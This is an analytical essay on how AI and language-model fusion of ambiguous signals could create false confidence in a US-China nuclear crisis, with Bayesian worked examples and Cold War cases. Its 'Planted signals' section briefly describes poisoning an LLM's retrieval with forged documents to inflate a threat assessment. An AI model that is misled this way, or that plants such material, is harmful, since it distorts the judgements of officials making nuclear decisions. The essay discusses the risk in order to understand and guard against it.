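# AI interpretation of ambiguous signals in a crisis between the United States and China

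## The signals in a US-China crisis and why they are ambiguous

In a crisis between nuclear powers, each government has to infer the other's intentions from incomplete evidence. For decades, human analysts have pieced together this evidence from sensors, computer networks, diplomatic contacts and public statements. AI systems can now combine it into one written assessment. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), Shanahan, a retired US Air Force lieutenant general, warned that this could give leaders false confidence in the information on which they base nuclear decisions.

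In a hypothetical crisis over Taiwan, the self-governing island that Beijing claims, Chinese and American warships are already at sea nearby. At two in the morning the US Navy loses track of a Chinese missile submarine it has been following. A few hours later technicians find an intruder in a US military network. Beijing stops answering Washington's calls, and by breakfast Chinese state media are threatening the United States with grave consequences.

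| Signal | A hostile explanation | An innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Lost submarine | It is moving into position to fire | It has left the area that the sensors cover |
| Network intrusion | Chinese operators are getting ready to disable the network | They are spying, as they do in quiet times |
| Unanswered calls | Chinese leaders have chosen war and see no use in talking | They have not yet agreed on what to say |
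| Threatening state media | The government is preparing the public for a war | Editors are playing to an angry audience at home |

Both intrusions and silence can have ordinary, innocent explanations. *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025), a U.S. Department of Defense report, notes that access gained for spying can later be used for an attack, so a defender may not be able to tell the purpose of a break-in from the break-in alone. The report also describes a purge that reached the Central Military Commission, China's highest military body. One of its two vice chairmen, He Weidong, dropped out of public view in March 2025 and was reportedly in detention. A call from Washington might go unanswered because the official it was meant for is under investigation. Beijing had also suspended its arms-control consultations with Washington in April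 2024, and a missing reply is less unusual between governments that rarely talk.

Analysts also cannot dismiss the hostile interpretations. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, in its *U.S. China Security and Foreign Affairs Year in Review* (2025), found that the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, had become better able to attack Taiwan with little advance warning. If an attack need not follow weeks of visible loading and mobilisation, analysts have to rely more on faint signs, which also have innocent explanations.

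### Why sensors lose things

A track is a running record of one object's position, course and speed. Software or a person predicts where the object should be next, and if a new detection falls near that point, they add it to the track. If none does for long enough, the track is considered lost. Losing track of a submarine means only that observers have stopped detecting it, not that they have seen it do anything.

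Once trackers lose contact with a submarine, the area where it could be grows quickly. A submarine moving at up to 10 knots could be anywhere within 60 nautical miles of its last known position after six hours, an area of about 11,300 square nautical miles. After twelve hours, the area is four times as large.

Many things can interrupt tracking. Satellites leave gaps in coverage between passes, clouds block optical cameras, and rough seas mask a submarine's noise. A sensor or data link can fail, or software can assign a detection to the wrong ship. An adversary can also jam sensors. The U.S. Department of Defense judges that China is probably developing jammers against the radar satellites that can produce images through cloud. Crews can also hide from sensors. In *Is It a Nuke?*, a study of weapons whose warheads outsiders cannot identify, Acton (2020) expected that Chinese efforts to obscure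 missile operations in a crisis might hamper American tracking once the missiles left their garrisons.

Hiding is hard to interpret because crews will hide whether they plan to fire or expect to be bombed. Drawing on Chinese-language sources, Zhang (2026) argues in *China's Nuclear Buildup* that China expanded its arsenal from about 290 warheads in 2019 to an estimated 620 mainly because it feared that US strikes and missile defences could leave it unable to retaliate. If Zhang is right, Chinese launchers and submarines would probably scatter and go quiet early in any serious crisis, whatever Beijing intended to do next.

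### From separate signs to one assessment

Intelligence services keep lists of warning indicators, which are observable events that analysts treat as possible signs of attack preparations, such as a call-up of reservists or a sudden movement of fuel. The absence of an expected event can also be an indicator. One example is diplomatic silence, when an expected reply, call or statement from the other government does not come.

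Machine fusion uses computers to combine reports from different kinds of sources into one picture. In its established form, the inputs are similar enough to combine mathematically. For example, when a radar and an infrared satellite observe the same missile, the software weights each measurement by its reliability. This often works well. *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* (Richter and Tom, 2026) criticizes how Chinese researchers want to use fusion, but acknowledges that it can reduce the effect of errors in any one sensor and keep a system working when one fails.

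The four signals over Taiwan are much less alike. A sonar contact, a network log, an unanswered telephone call and an editorial have no common unit of measurement. But each can be described in words, so a large language model (LLM) can consider them together. An LLM is an AI system trained on text that can summarise, answer questions and draft reports. Given the four descriptions, it can produce a fluent paragraph about Beijing's intentions, and the paragraph may be just as fluent if the events are unrelated. A single judgement that combines the signals in this way is a fused assessment. How much confidence it deserves depends on how likely an attack was beforehand and whether the signals have separate causes, neither of which can be determined from how well the paragraph is written.

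The software that presents such an assessment to an official is a decision-support system, which informs or advises a human decision-maker without making the decision. It can affect nuclear decisions even if it is outside the nuclear command system. In September 2025, Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems or formal decision procedures. But he thought its use in neighbouring systems was all but certain, and pointed out that the people making nuclear decisions may not know that AI has shaped the information they see. The boundary between command systems and neighbouring ones may be less clear than this suggests. *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (Saalman, 2026), a survey that relies heavily on technical, media and industry reports, lists decision-making and situational awareness among the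 AI functions in China's radars and early-warning platforms.

### Detecting a launch and judging intent

People discussing AI and nuclear warning tend to confuse the question of whether a missile is on its way with the question of whether the adversary means to attack.

The first question has a physical answer. Infrared satellites can detect the intense heat of a ballistic missile's engine, and ground radars can then follow the missile along a fairly predictable path. The sensors may be wrong, but everyone will know the correct answer within the hour.

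Sensors cannot detect intent directly. Intent depends on what a few people in Beijing have decided, or would decide if Washington did this or that, and they may not have decided anything yet. Sensors can supply clues. A photograph of the lost submarine back at its pier would rule out one hostile explanation, but a photograph of it at sea would leave both explanations possible. Saalman cites a 2018 report from Tsinghua University in Beijing, which argued that more efficient reconnaissance can give leaders more credible information when nuclear powers distrust each other and struggle to guess each other's intentions. That seems right for information about where forces are, but much less obviously right for information about their purpose.

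The two questions also leave leaders different amounts of time. Shanahan notes that they may have only minutes to decide whether to launch on warning, but days or weeks in other scenarios. More time is safer in that people can check information. But Acton points out that uncertainty before a launch can last much longer than uncertainty after one, so governments have time to act on a mistaken belief in ways that a few minutes would not allow. They can raise an alert, disperse bombers or strike first with conventional weapons, and the other side must then interpret each of these signals.

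### Entanglement and inadvertent escalation

Those interpretations get harder when nuclear and conventional forces share bases, sensors, networks or missile types. The term for this sharing is entanglement.

China's DF-26, for example, is an intermediate-range missile that can carry either a conventional or a nuclear warhead, and the U.S. Department of Defense considers it well suited to a low-yield nuclear one. An American commander who sees DF-26 launchers leaving their base may not be able to tell which kind of warhead they carry. Conventionally armed DF-26s threaten US ships and airfields, and destroying them is an ordinary act of war, but nuclear-armed ones are part of the force China relies on to deter a nuclear attack. If the commander strikes missiles he thinks are conventional and they are actually nuclear, Beijing may conclude that the United States has begun to destroy its nuclear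 forces. This would be inadvertent escalation, in which one side does something it does not expect the other to see as escalatory.

Acton sorts such mistakes into false positives, where someone takes a non-nuclear weapon for a nuclear one, and false negatives, where someone takes a nuclear weapon for a conventional one. The commander's error is a false negative. Acton thinks analysts misreading poor information are about equally likely to err in either direction, but leaders who receive an uncertain answer may assume the worst, which would make false positives more likely overall. China appears to keep its nuclear and conventional missile brigades separate, both geographically and in its chain of command. This should help, but it may not in a crisis, because nuclear and conventional versions of the same missile may deploy to overlapping areas.

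Entanglement extends to command posts. According to an analysis that Saalman cites, China's early-warning sensors send information to joint theatre command posts, which would also help run a conventional war. An American strike on these posts meant to disrupt an invasion of Taiwan could therefore also damage China's ability to detect an incoming nuclear attack.

### China's early-warning counterstrike posture

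For most of its nuclear history, China planned to absorb a nuclear attack and retaliate afterwards. Under that plan, a false alarm would not trigger a Chinese launch, because no warheads would arrive.

China is now building the ability to launch its missiles when it receives warning of an incoming strike, before the first enemy warhead detonates. The U.S. Department of Defense calls this an early-warning counterstrike capability.

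1. Infrared satellites reportedly detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of launch.
2. An alert reaches a command centre within three to four minutes.
3. Large ground radars, which can see missiles thousands of kilometres away, probably corroborate the alert and add data.
4. Commanders can then order a counterstrike from silos, of which China has probably loaded more than 100 with solid-fuel missiles.

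In December 2024 the PLA fired several intercontinental missiles in quick succession from a training centre, which the Pentagon takes as a sign that it can launch quickly from many silos. The Pentagon qualifies much of this account with "probably", and expects China to keep refining the capability and training to use it for the rest of the decade. This is still a large change from 2020, when Acton was writing. At that time only the United States and Russia could respond with nuclear weapons before incoming warheads detonated, so only they could start a nuclear war by misreading a radar screen.

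An intercontinental missile takes roughly half an hour to arrive. Detecting it, raising the alert, finding the leadership and launching a response take up most of that time, leaving little in which to discover that the alarm was false. Richter and Tom, writing for the Jamestown Foundation, a research institute in Washington, think the PLA prefers speed to procedural safeguards. They cite a 2018 analysis of 904 Chinese technical writings on AI, whose authors worried mainly about missing a real attack, and praise for a Rocket Force research official who had removed security measures that slowed command and control. They also suspect that China lacks a firm version of the American rule that two different kinds of sensor must confirm an attack. Sensor fusion makes such a rule harder to apply, because once software has merged the data into one verdict, an operator may no longer be able to tell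 which sensor detected what.

Their evidence consists mostly of journal articles and public statements, and they acknowledge that outsiders cannot know China's actual procedures with high confidence. Some of the evidence also goes against their conclusion. In a 2021 *PLA Daily* article, a Chinese expert cited the false alarms of 1980 and 1983 to argue against automated retaliation.

The posture also links the question of launch to the question of intent. Officers who see a single alarm in a quiet week will suspect a fault. If they have spent three days reading assessments that the United States is preparing to strike, the same alarm will look like the attack they were expecting. A mistaken judgement of intent, formed slowly and without any sign of a launch, can therefore determine how people interpret a sensor reading that they have only minutes to check.

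### American signals as Beijing receives them

Beijing has the same difficulty with American behaviour. All US aircraft with a nuclear role can also fly conventional missions, and Acton notes that the US military does not group them separately by role. A Chinese expert, whom Richter and Tom cite, argued in 2022 that once a Tomahawk cruise missile is in flight it is virtually impossible to tell whether its warhead is nuclear. (American Tomahawks have been conventional for years, but that reassures only someone who believes it.)

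The United States and China can interpret an event differently even when one of them announces it in advance. On 6 July 2026, a Chinese submarine fired a missile with a dummy warhead into the Pacific. China's defence ministry said its advance notice showed openness, according to Global Times' *China's advance notification of submarine missile launch test shows openness, transparency* (2026). The US State Department complained that the notice came only hours ahead and lacked key details, according to Frontado's *US says China gave only hours’ warning before Pacific submarine missile launch* (2026). Outside experts also disagreed about which missile it was. In *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) took it to be a JL-2, which cannot reach the continental United States from waters near China. According to MarineLink's *China Alarms Other Pacific Powers With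 Missile Test* (2026), a military expert quoted in Chinese state media thought it was probably the JL-3, which has a longer range and can reach the continental United States from those waters.

A more serious example came in the autumn of 2020. In September, American airmen took part in a drone exercise in California wearing a patch that showed a Reaper drone over an outline of China. Robson (2020) reported in *Air Force patch showing Reaper drone over outline of China vexes Beijing* that the exercise involved three drones. The *Global Times*, a nationalist state tabloid, called it a "strategic signal" of preparations for war, and rumours spread that Washington planned to attack Chinese-claimed islands in the South China Sea. The *South China Morning Post* reported that in late October China's defence ministry said the US defence secretary, Mark Esper, had denied the rumours.

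The fear seems to have spread beyond the newspapers. General Mark Milley, then the most senior US officer, told the Senate a year later that intelligence had led American officials to believe the Chinese were worried about a US attack. He was certain that President Trump did not intend one, according to Rev's *Gen. Mark Milley Testimony on Calls with China Transcript* (2021). The intelligence remains secret, so outsiders cannot tell how much the patch contributed to the worry or how far up the Chinese leadership it went. Milley spoke by phone with his Chinese counterpart, General Li Zuocheng, on 30 October 2020 and again on 8 January 2021, and told him that no attack was coming.

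## How combining weak signals can create false confidence

An assessment that China is probably preparing to attack rests on a long series of earlier judgements that the official reading it does not see. For example, software or analysts may have already concluded that a noise was a submarine, that an intruder worked for the Chinese military, and that the two were connected. Each judgement may have been reasonable, but each was also uncertain. If that uncertainty is not reported along with each judgement, the final assessment will sound more certain than the evidence justifies.

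### From a sonar contact to a judgement of intent

Engineers often describe these steps with the JDL model, which takes its name from the Joint Directors of Laboratories, a US Defense Department committee whose data fusion group devised it. Llinas, Bowman and colleagues (2004), in *Revisiting the JDL Data Fusion Model II*, give these levels:

| Level | What the system estimates | In the Taiwan example |
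|---|---|---|
| 0 | Signals | A faint tone in the sonar data comes from a propeller |
| 1 | Individual objects | The propeller belongs to a Chinese missile submarine on a certain course |
| 2 | Relationships and situations | The submarine and the network intruder are taking part in one operation |
| 3 | Consequences for one's own side | The operation threatens American forces |

Level 4 manages the process itself, for instance by sending an aircraft to look again. The numbering varies. *Reclassifying Fusion*, a critique of the JDL scheme, counts at least ten sets of names still in use, and the meaning of "Level 2" differs considerably between them.

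Information about uncertainty can be lost as early as detection. Sonar software compares patterns in the noise with a threshold and reports those that exceed it. Unless the software also reports how strong each sound was, nobody who later uses the detections can tell a sound that barely passed from one that passed easily.

When software links detections into tracks, it may have to choose which of two nearby vessels a new detection belongs to. If it keeps only the likelier answer, it treats a 60% guess as fact when it estimates a submarine's course. A well-designed tracker also increases its stated uncertainty for as long as it detects nothing. *Modified Covariance Intersection for Data Fusion in Distributed Non-homogeneous Monitoring Systems Network* (2019) describes a way to combine two stations' estimates that accounts for this growing uncertainty and for how often each station misses a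 target. Someone who reads only "lost track" in a report learns neither how uncertain the estimate has become nor how often the sensors miss targets.

Matching reports to the same actor is hard because the reports may have nothing physical in common. Suppose analysts are 80% sure that the sonar contact was a missile submarine and 70% sure that the intruder worked for the PLA. If the two judgements are independent, there is a 56% chance that both are right. But a database may store only the more likely answer to each question, without the probabilities, and the next program to read it will treat both answers as facts.

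The system then has to determine how the actors are related. Steinberg (2006), in *A Model for Situation and Threat Assessment*, points out that most relationships of interest cannot be observed and have to be inferred, for example by reasoning that two units in radio contact are probably cooperating. Facts about each party separately are not enough. In Steinberg's example, knowing that a man is healthy, wealthy and wise does not tell you whom he married. Similarly, strong evidence that a submarine is missing and that an intruder is in a network does not establish that the two are part of a joint plan.

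Inferring intent takes a further step. Steinberg adopts a definition of threat as the product of capability, opportunity and intent. Sensors are good at detecting the first two, but that evidence can mislead in a crisis because Chinese missile submarines are capable of firing every day of the year, whether or not Beijing intends to attack. A system with plenty of evidence about capability can produce a long and well-sourced threat assessment in which the part about intent is almost entirely assumption. Beijing's intent may also depend on what it thinks Washington is about to do, so an American estimate of that intent has to include an estimate of what Beijing expects.

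Llinas and colleagues describe how conclusions at a higher level of data fusion can flow back to inform a lower one. This often makes sense, because an operator who knows that a submarine is in the area will interpret a faint tone better than one who does not. But it also allows circular reasoning. If a system has concluded that Chinese submarines are moving into firing positions, it may classify an unclear noise as a submarine, then count that submarine as evidence for the original conclusion. Llinas and colleagues call for a check on whether information passed between levels is consistent, and a rule for when to stop passing it. They also note that most common fusion methods assume equally reliable sources, an assumption that is unlikely to hold for a sonar array and a newspaper.

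A person or an AI system then has to summarize the results in writing. The four levels in the table don't include this step, although it may be where most of the remaining doubt disappears. "Consistent with an attack" becomes "indicates an attack", and the other possible explanations are left out. Llinas and colleagues describe a design that keeps every report, including those that contradict the preferred picture, so that later evidence can revive one that was discarded, but a three-sentence summary is too short to include them all.

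### What changes when a language model writes the assessment

A statistical tracker expresses its uncertainty as a number and updates that number using equations. Engineers can check it by comparing the tracker's actual errors with the errors that its stated uncertainty implies, as the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) recommends. If a submarine is repeatedly found further from its predicted position than the stated uncertainty implies, the tracker is overconfident, perhaps because two of its inputs share an error that the model omits.

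An LLM that drafts from retrieved reports works differently. A search program selects passages that match a query, and the model produces text, word by word, from the query and those passages. It can write "low confidence", sometimes correctly, but no equation derives that phrase from the evidence. It can also hallucinate, or state something false as fact. Checking does not necessarily help. Kawada and Kellis (2026) found in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* that models often adopted answers they had correctly rejected when asked to check them. And a claim about Beijing's intentions cannot be compared with a new measurement every few seconds. By the time anyone learns the true answer, the assessment has already influenced decisions.

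An LLM's assessment depends as much on what the search retrieves as on how the model writes it up. A query about signs of Chinese attack preparations will return passages about such signs, but it may miss the maintenance log that explains the lost sonar contact, because the log does not mention China. An LLM could use the log if the search found it, whereas a tracker could not use it at all.

### The four signals in numbers

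Probability theory says how much the signals should change an official's mind. Before any of them arrives, an attack has some base rate, meaning how probable it is before anyone considers the new evidence. Each signal then has a likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the signal is if an attack is coming than if it is not. Bayes' rule in odds form combines them:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio 1 × likelihood ratio 2 × …

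The multiplication is valid only if the signals are independent given each explanation. This means that if an attack is coming, losing the submarine must not change the probability of an intrusion, and the same must be true if all is calm.

All the numbers in the example below are invented. The prior probability of an attack is 1%, and the only alternative is calm.

| Signal | Probability if attack | Probability if calm | Likelihood ratio |
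|---|---|---|---|
| Lost track | 0.6 | 0.2 | 3 |
| Intrusion | 0.6 | 0.2 | 3 |
| Diplomatic silence | 0.8 | 0.2 | 4 |
| Hostile rhetoric | 0.8 | 0.4 | 2 |

The ratios multiply to 72. The prior odds are 1 to 99, so the posterior odds are 72 to 99, and the probability of an attack is 72/171, or about 42%. Even silence, the strongest signal, would raise the probability only from 1% to about 4% on its own. If the assumptions are right, 42% is the correct answer and should frighten an official. But an attack is still less likely than not, which is easy to forget after reading that four separate indicators all suggest an attack.

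But the assumptions are doing a lot of work. Changing one at a time gives:

| Change | Probability of attack |
|---|---|
| None | 42% |
| One network fault caused both the lost track and the apparent intrusion | about 20% |
| Silence is equally likely in calm | about 15% |
| A defensive alert is a third possible explanation | 8% |
| The prior is 0.1% instead of 1% | about 7% |

The network fault is a common cause, a single event that produces several signals that look like separate confirmations. The lost track and the intrusion therefore count as one signal with a likelihood ratio of 3, and the product of the ratios falls to 24. This still favors the attack hypothesis, because it assumes that the fault itself is three times as likely before an attack as in calm. If the fault were an ordinary breakdown, equally likely in both cases, both signals would drop out of the calculation and the probability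 of an attack would be about 7%.

Chinese officials have failed to answer in past crises. If Beijing often fails to answer in calm periods too, its silence provides little or no evidence. A signal that is equally likely either way has a ratio of 1 and should not change anyone's estimate. The remaining ratios multiply to 18.

Adding a defensive alert to the possible explanations weakens the inference of an attack in a different way. Suppose the initial probabilities are 89% for calm, 10% for an alert prompted by China's fear of an American strike, and 1% for an attack. Suppose also that an alert would produce all four signals with the same probabilities as an attack. Submarines would leave quietly, operators would probe American networks for warning of a strike, officials would stop talking, and editors would publish threats. The signals reduce the probability of calm to about 10%, but they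 cannot distinguish an attack from an alert. The alert therefore remains ten times as probable as the attack, at 82% against 8%.

The original calculation allowed only two explanations, calm and attack, so it treated anything that was not calm as an attack. More signals of the same kind would not have revealed the mistake. Analysts would need to look for something an attacker would do but a frightened defender would not, such as loading troops onto landing ships. The first column of numbers deserves suspicion for the same reason, because people can easily imagine an attack producing each signal and are less likely to ask what else would produce it.

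The prior is the hardest assumption to settle, yet changing it from 1% to 10% raises the probability given by the same four signals to 89%. Weather forecasters can estimate a prior from records of past storms, but in *Applying AI to Strategic Warning*, a joint study by American and British research institutes, Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy (2025) note that the geopolitical events of most interest are rare and that the data about them are scarce and inconsistent. More computing power will not supply a long record of nuclear-armed states attacking each other. If an LLM's wording implies a probability, it also implies a prior, and when the LLM doesn't state that prior, nobody can see what it was.

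Corrections can also raise the estimated probability of attack. If Beijing leaves such a call unanswered only 5% of the time in calm periods, silence is 16 times as likely when an attack is coming as when it is not, and the estimate rises to about 74%.

The table of likelihoods also rests on the unstated assumption that someone chose the four signals in advance. A machine that watches a thousand indicators, each of which looks odd on one calm day in a hundred, will find about ten odd ones on an average calm day. If it then selects the four that best fit an attack, their individual likelihood ratios no longer mean much, because it would nearly always find at least four odd indicators on a calm day. A sound calculation would also include the indicators that stayed normal. A machine's ability to search more widely than any human analyst therefore helps it find real signs but also makes this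 mistake easier to make.

### Counting one report several times

A common cause can also arise inside the intelligence system, when one observation reaches the analyst by several routes. For example, the crew of an American aircraft loses track of a Chinese submarine and files a report. A naval headquarters summarises the report, an ally repeats the summary, and a journalist hears about it from an official at the ally's defence ministry. A search program may then find three or four documents that describe the missing submarine in different words.

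If software counted three of the signals as separate evidence, it would multiply by 3 three times when it should do so only once. The combined ratio would rise from 72 to 648, and the estimated probability of attack from 42% to 87%, without any new observation.

Related reports are often not exact copies, so removing all but one can discard useful information. Two analysts who study the same photograph, for example, may each notice something the other missed. In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) cite a formula from the statistics of expert opinion for how many independent sources a group of related sources is worth. If *k* sources have normally distributed errors of equal variance, with correlation *ρ* between each pair, they are worth *k* / [1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*] independent sources. With a correlation of 0.5, five sources are worth about 1.7 independent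 ones. A hundred are worth slightly less than two, so reports after the first few add very little information.

Shao and colleagues also calculated exact answers for a simpler case, in which each report is a yes or no that is right 65% of the time. Three agreeing reports from one source should count as three reports if their errors are independent, 1.7 if the correlation between the errors is 0.3, about 1.3 if it is 0.6, and one if the reports are copies. Counting each source once is therefore correct only for copies. This rule helped one of the models they tested when the reports were copies, but made two others less accurate when the reports were independent.

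How much weight to give a set of reports depends on how they are related. Judging that requires provenance, the record of which sources a claim rests on and how someone derived it from them. A fluently written paragraph usually lacks this record. Without it, a model may give a claim more weight just because it is repeated. *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness* (2026) cites an experiment by Schuster and colleagues in which repeating one source word for word swayed models as strongly as real agreement among several sources.

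Agreement between AI systems can also create false confidence. If three models are trained on much the same text and given the same reports, their shared conclusion that Beijing is preparing to attack is closer to one assessment than to three independent ones. An official relying on them may not know that they were given the same reports.

Statisticians who cannot measure the correlation between the errors in two estimates can use covariance intersection, a cautious method that assumes nothing about how the errors are related. *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026) gives the example of two estimates that each have a variance (a measure of spread) of 1. Combining them halves the variance to 0.5 if their errors are independent, while covariance intersection leaves it at 1, so the result is no more precise than either estimate alone. This avoids false confidence, but it loses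 the whole benefit of a second estimate if the errors are in fact independent. The method works on positions and velocities, and there is no comparable version for combining a sonar report with an editorial.

Overconfidence can also be hard to undo. *Collaborative Bearing Estimation Using Set Membership Methods (2023)* explains why this happens in trackers. The standard method weights each estimate by its stated precision, so an estimate whose stated precision is much too high dominates the result, and later, better measurements hardly change it. Similarly, if an assessment in a Taiwan crisis had reached 87% by counting the same report three times, contrary evidence, such as a call from Beijing the next morning, would change it less than it should.

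### Planted signals

An adversary, or a third party that wants the United States and China to fight, can also produce misleading signals on purpose. Steinberg lists decoys, deceptive jamming and propaganda among the sources a fusion system has to handle, and notes that the system must estimate even a source's allegiance.

To account for deception, the probability of seeing an intrusion in calm must include the chance that somebody faked a Chinese one. If that raises it from 0.2 to 0.6, the likelihood ratio for the intrusion drops to 1 and the probability of attack falls from 42% to about 20%. A forger who knows which indicators the software monitors can be more convincing by faking several at once, such as an intrusion and a speech. A system that treats agreement between different kinds of source as a sign of truth will then give both more weight.

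Language models make a new kind of deception possible, in which a forger need only place a document where the search program will find it. Instructions meant to prevent hallucination can make this worse. In *RAG-Stress* (2026), which included trivia tests on two small models, telling the models to prioritise retrieved documents was associated with more answers that followed an altered passage. Johnson (2020), in *Delegating Strategic Decision-Making to Machines*, worried that fake news and deepfakes from outside groups might lead nuclear states to exaggerate a threat. According to Singer's *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), the PLA has recently used war games to practise for battles in which each side uses AI to try to distort what the other's AI perceives.

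A government planning a surprise attack would try to hide its intentions. For as long as it could, it would answer the telephone, keep its newspapers polite and leave its submarines where the Americans could follow them. If so, the probabilities in the attack column are too high, and a quiet day is less reassuring than the calculation implies. A system tuned to obvious hostility may detect anger and fear better than it detects a careful attacker.

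### When each side's precautions become the other's evidence

Two warning systems can also mislead each other without any deception. Suppose the American assessment reaches 42% and Washington disperses its bombers as a precaution. Chinese software records the dispersal as a sign of American attack preparations, and Beijing sends its missile launchers out of their garrisons, which American satellites then detect.

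If launchers are three times as likely to leave before an attack as in calm times, the American system will multiply the odds by another 3, raising the probability from 42% to 69%. But Beijing would probably have dispersed the launchers after the American move whatever it intended, so the multiplier should be close to 1 and the probability should stay near 42%. The system errs by applying a likelihood from ordinary times to an act that its own side has provoked. To avoid this error, it would need data on what American forces had just done and what China could see of it, and an intelligence system built to watch China may contain neither.

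*State Estimation* (2026) describes a simpler engineering version of this problem, in which two estimators pass a single measurement back and forth and each treats what it receives as new and independent. Their stated uncertainty shrinks towards zero even though they have no new measurements. *Dynamics of Information Diffusion and Social Sensing* (2014) uses the term "data incest" for a related mistake, in which a member of a network multiplies together the beliefs of friends who have all been listening to one another.

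A crisis is more dangerous than this. The Chinese launchers really have moved, so the American system is not just picking up its own earlier output, and the fear behind the move may change what Beijing intends. A government convinced it is about to lose its missiles has a stronger reason to use them first. The 69% estimate would then have been wrong when the software produced it but might become right later, partly because Washington acted on it.

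Two groups of human analysts can frighten each other in this way without AI, and Cold War officers sometimes read separate events as one pattern. AI could speed up the process. If both sides' software updates within minutes, each side may react several times before anyone calls to ask what the first move was for.

### Scenarios that software invents

AI systems can also generate scenarios of what Beijing might do next, with maps, timings and an estimated probability for each. Some scholars of nuclear strategy think this is more dangerous than ordinary forecasting. They argue that if software keeps producing vivid stories of nuclear escalation, planners may come to treat a remote possibility as a normal thing to prepare for, and that officials may mistake a guess about intent for a finding when the software attaches a precise figure to an ambiguous act. They also argue that if governments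 act on these scenarios, the adversary will react to the precautions, which may turn the imagined crisis into a real one.

Under Bayes' rule, a generated scenario should not change anyone's estimate of the risk of attack if the software would have written the same story in calm, because its likelihood ratio is then 1. The same applies to numbers from repeated simulation. If 82 runs out of 100 end in a Chinese missile strike, that figure describes how the simulation behaves, which depends on its design and training data. Histories and strategic studies contain far more about escalation than about crises that subsided, so a model trained on them could well be biased towards predicting war. An official who raises their estimate of the risk of attack because of the 82% figure is treating the model's assumptions as evidence.

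The argument is weaker as a claim about scenarios in general. In the worked example, considering another scenario, the defensive alert, was one of the most effective corrections to the false alarm. Software that suggested it unprompted would have lowered the probability of attack from 42% to 8%. The harm comes from producing many detailed stories of one kind and few of the other, or from ranking them by how dramatic they are, and a designer can change both. The argument's supporters accept that good design and good institutions might lead to restraint instead.

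The evidence for the argument is also weak. Writers have illustrated it mainly with fictional crises in which officers overrule a cautious analyst because the machine's figure is so high. These stories show how the mechanism could work, but they do not measure how often people would behave that way. The effect depends on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, and only experiments with people can measure how strong that bias is. It seems easier to defend Johnson's earlier, more modest warning that decision-support tools may tempt commanders to act with certainty when caution would serve them better.

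### The case for fusion

The errors described above lie in how people or machines combine evidence, and they don't justify refusing to combine it. A government that refuses still has to decide what to do, and an official who has heard only about the lost submarine may be in a worse position than one who has heard about all the signals.

Combining signals reduces error quickly when they really are independent. In the worked example, calm produces a lost track 20% of the time, so an alarm based on that signal alone would often be false. Calm produces all four signals together only 0.32% of the time, although an alarm that required all four would go off in only 23% of attacks. Combining signals can also lower the estimate. A system that does the arithmetic correctly gives an answered call as much weight as an unanswered one, which most frightened people don't do. If Beijing had answered the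 telephone and the other three signals had stayed the same, the likelihood ratio for the call would have been 1/4 instead of 4, and the probability of attack would have been about 4% instead of 42%.

AI might do the most good by finding the facts that would calm a crisis. These are often dull and stored somewhere else, such as in a repair log, a notice about an exercise, or a list of officials who are abroad. Balakrishnan and colleagues point out that human analysts sometimes leave out relevant data because they don't know the source exists, and that they can become attached to their existing view of how the world works. Software that reads everything could find the repair log in time, while no analyst working through the night on submarine reports would have looked for it. In the example, the log would lower the probability of attack from 42% to about 7%.

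A second benefit is that AI could give leaders more time to think by shortening delays in intelligence. McDonnell, Chesnut and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations*, a study by the research organisation CNA for the US State Department, recall that at the start of the Cuban missile crisis, senior officials were first warned at least 36 hours after Soviet forces in Cuba were photographed. Analysts had to wait for the film to arrive, then develop and interpret it. The researchers also suggest software that warns a government when its own routine missile test or reconnaissance flight might cross the other side's red line. That would address the feedback problem before the adversary has anything to misread.

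They also propose that AI advisers could deliberately lean towards de-escalation, since a president cannot count on having an adviser who stubbornly opposes war. That would build a policy preference into the software rather than improve its assessment of the evidence.

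## Cold War cases in which separate events were read together

Cold War officials combined weak signals by hand or with computers far simpler than today's. Episodes from 1956 and 1983 show several of the errors described above, though in one of them an officer avoided an error by combining evidence. Some episodes are better documented than others, and the best-known story about 1956 is partly wrong.

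### Suez, November 1956

On 5 November 1956 British and French troops landed in Egypt to take back the Suez Canal, which Egypt had nationalised in July. The same day the Soviet premier, Nikolai Bulganin, sent letters to London and Paris that hinted at rocket attacks if the invasion went on. Soviet troops were crushing a revolution in Hungary at the time.

In the usual story, four reports then reached American commanders at about the same time, and together they looked like the start of a Soviet attack. The German political foundation Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, in *A series of misinterpretations*, writes that they almost set off nuclear strikes under a NATO plan. Each report later received an innocent explanation:

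| Report | Explanation in the usual story |
|---|---|
| Unidentified aircraft over Turkey | A flock of swans |
| Soviet fighters over Syria | An air force escort for the Syrian president |
| A British bomber shot down over Syria | An emergency landing |
| Soviet warships on the move | A routine exercise |

In the foundation's version, NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command, nearly triggered the strikes, but NORAD did not exist until 1957. The evidence for the rest of the story is mixed.

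*A hammer on a gigantic pistol being pulled back* (Maloney, 2026), a history of the crisis that draws on declassified records, reports that Syrian pilots in Meteor jets shot down the bomber, a Canberra on a reconnaissance flight. So the original report was right about the shooting, and the later "innocent" explanation is wrong. But British sources misidentified the attackers. According to the aviation history site ACIG, they blamed MiG-15s flown by Soviet or Czech instructors, partly because they assumed that no Arab pilot could have shot the bomber down. On 7 November President Eisenhower's intelligence bulletin reported that MiGs had allegedly shot down two Canberras. That day Anthony Eden, the British prime minister, told him that two "unmistakably Russian" planes had attacked British air facilities. Eisenhower may therefore have heard about one lost bomber twice, once as the loss of two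 bombers and once as a separate Soviet raid.

The escort is plausible. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on the diplomacy of 2 November reports that the Syrian president, Shukri al-Quwatli, was on a state visit to the Soviet Union, so he would soon have been flying home. The note does not mention fighters. Syria had no qualified MiG pilots, and most of its MiGs were still in crates, so if MiGs did escort him, Syrians were probably not flying them.

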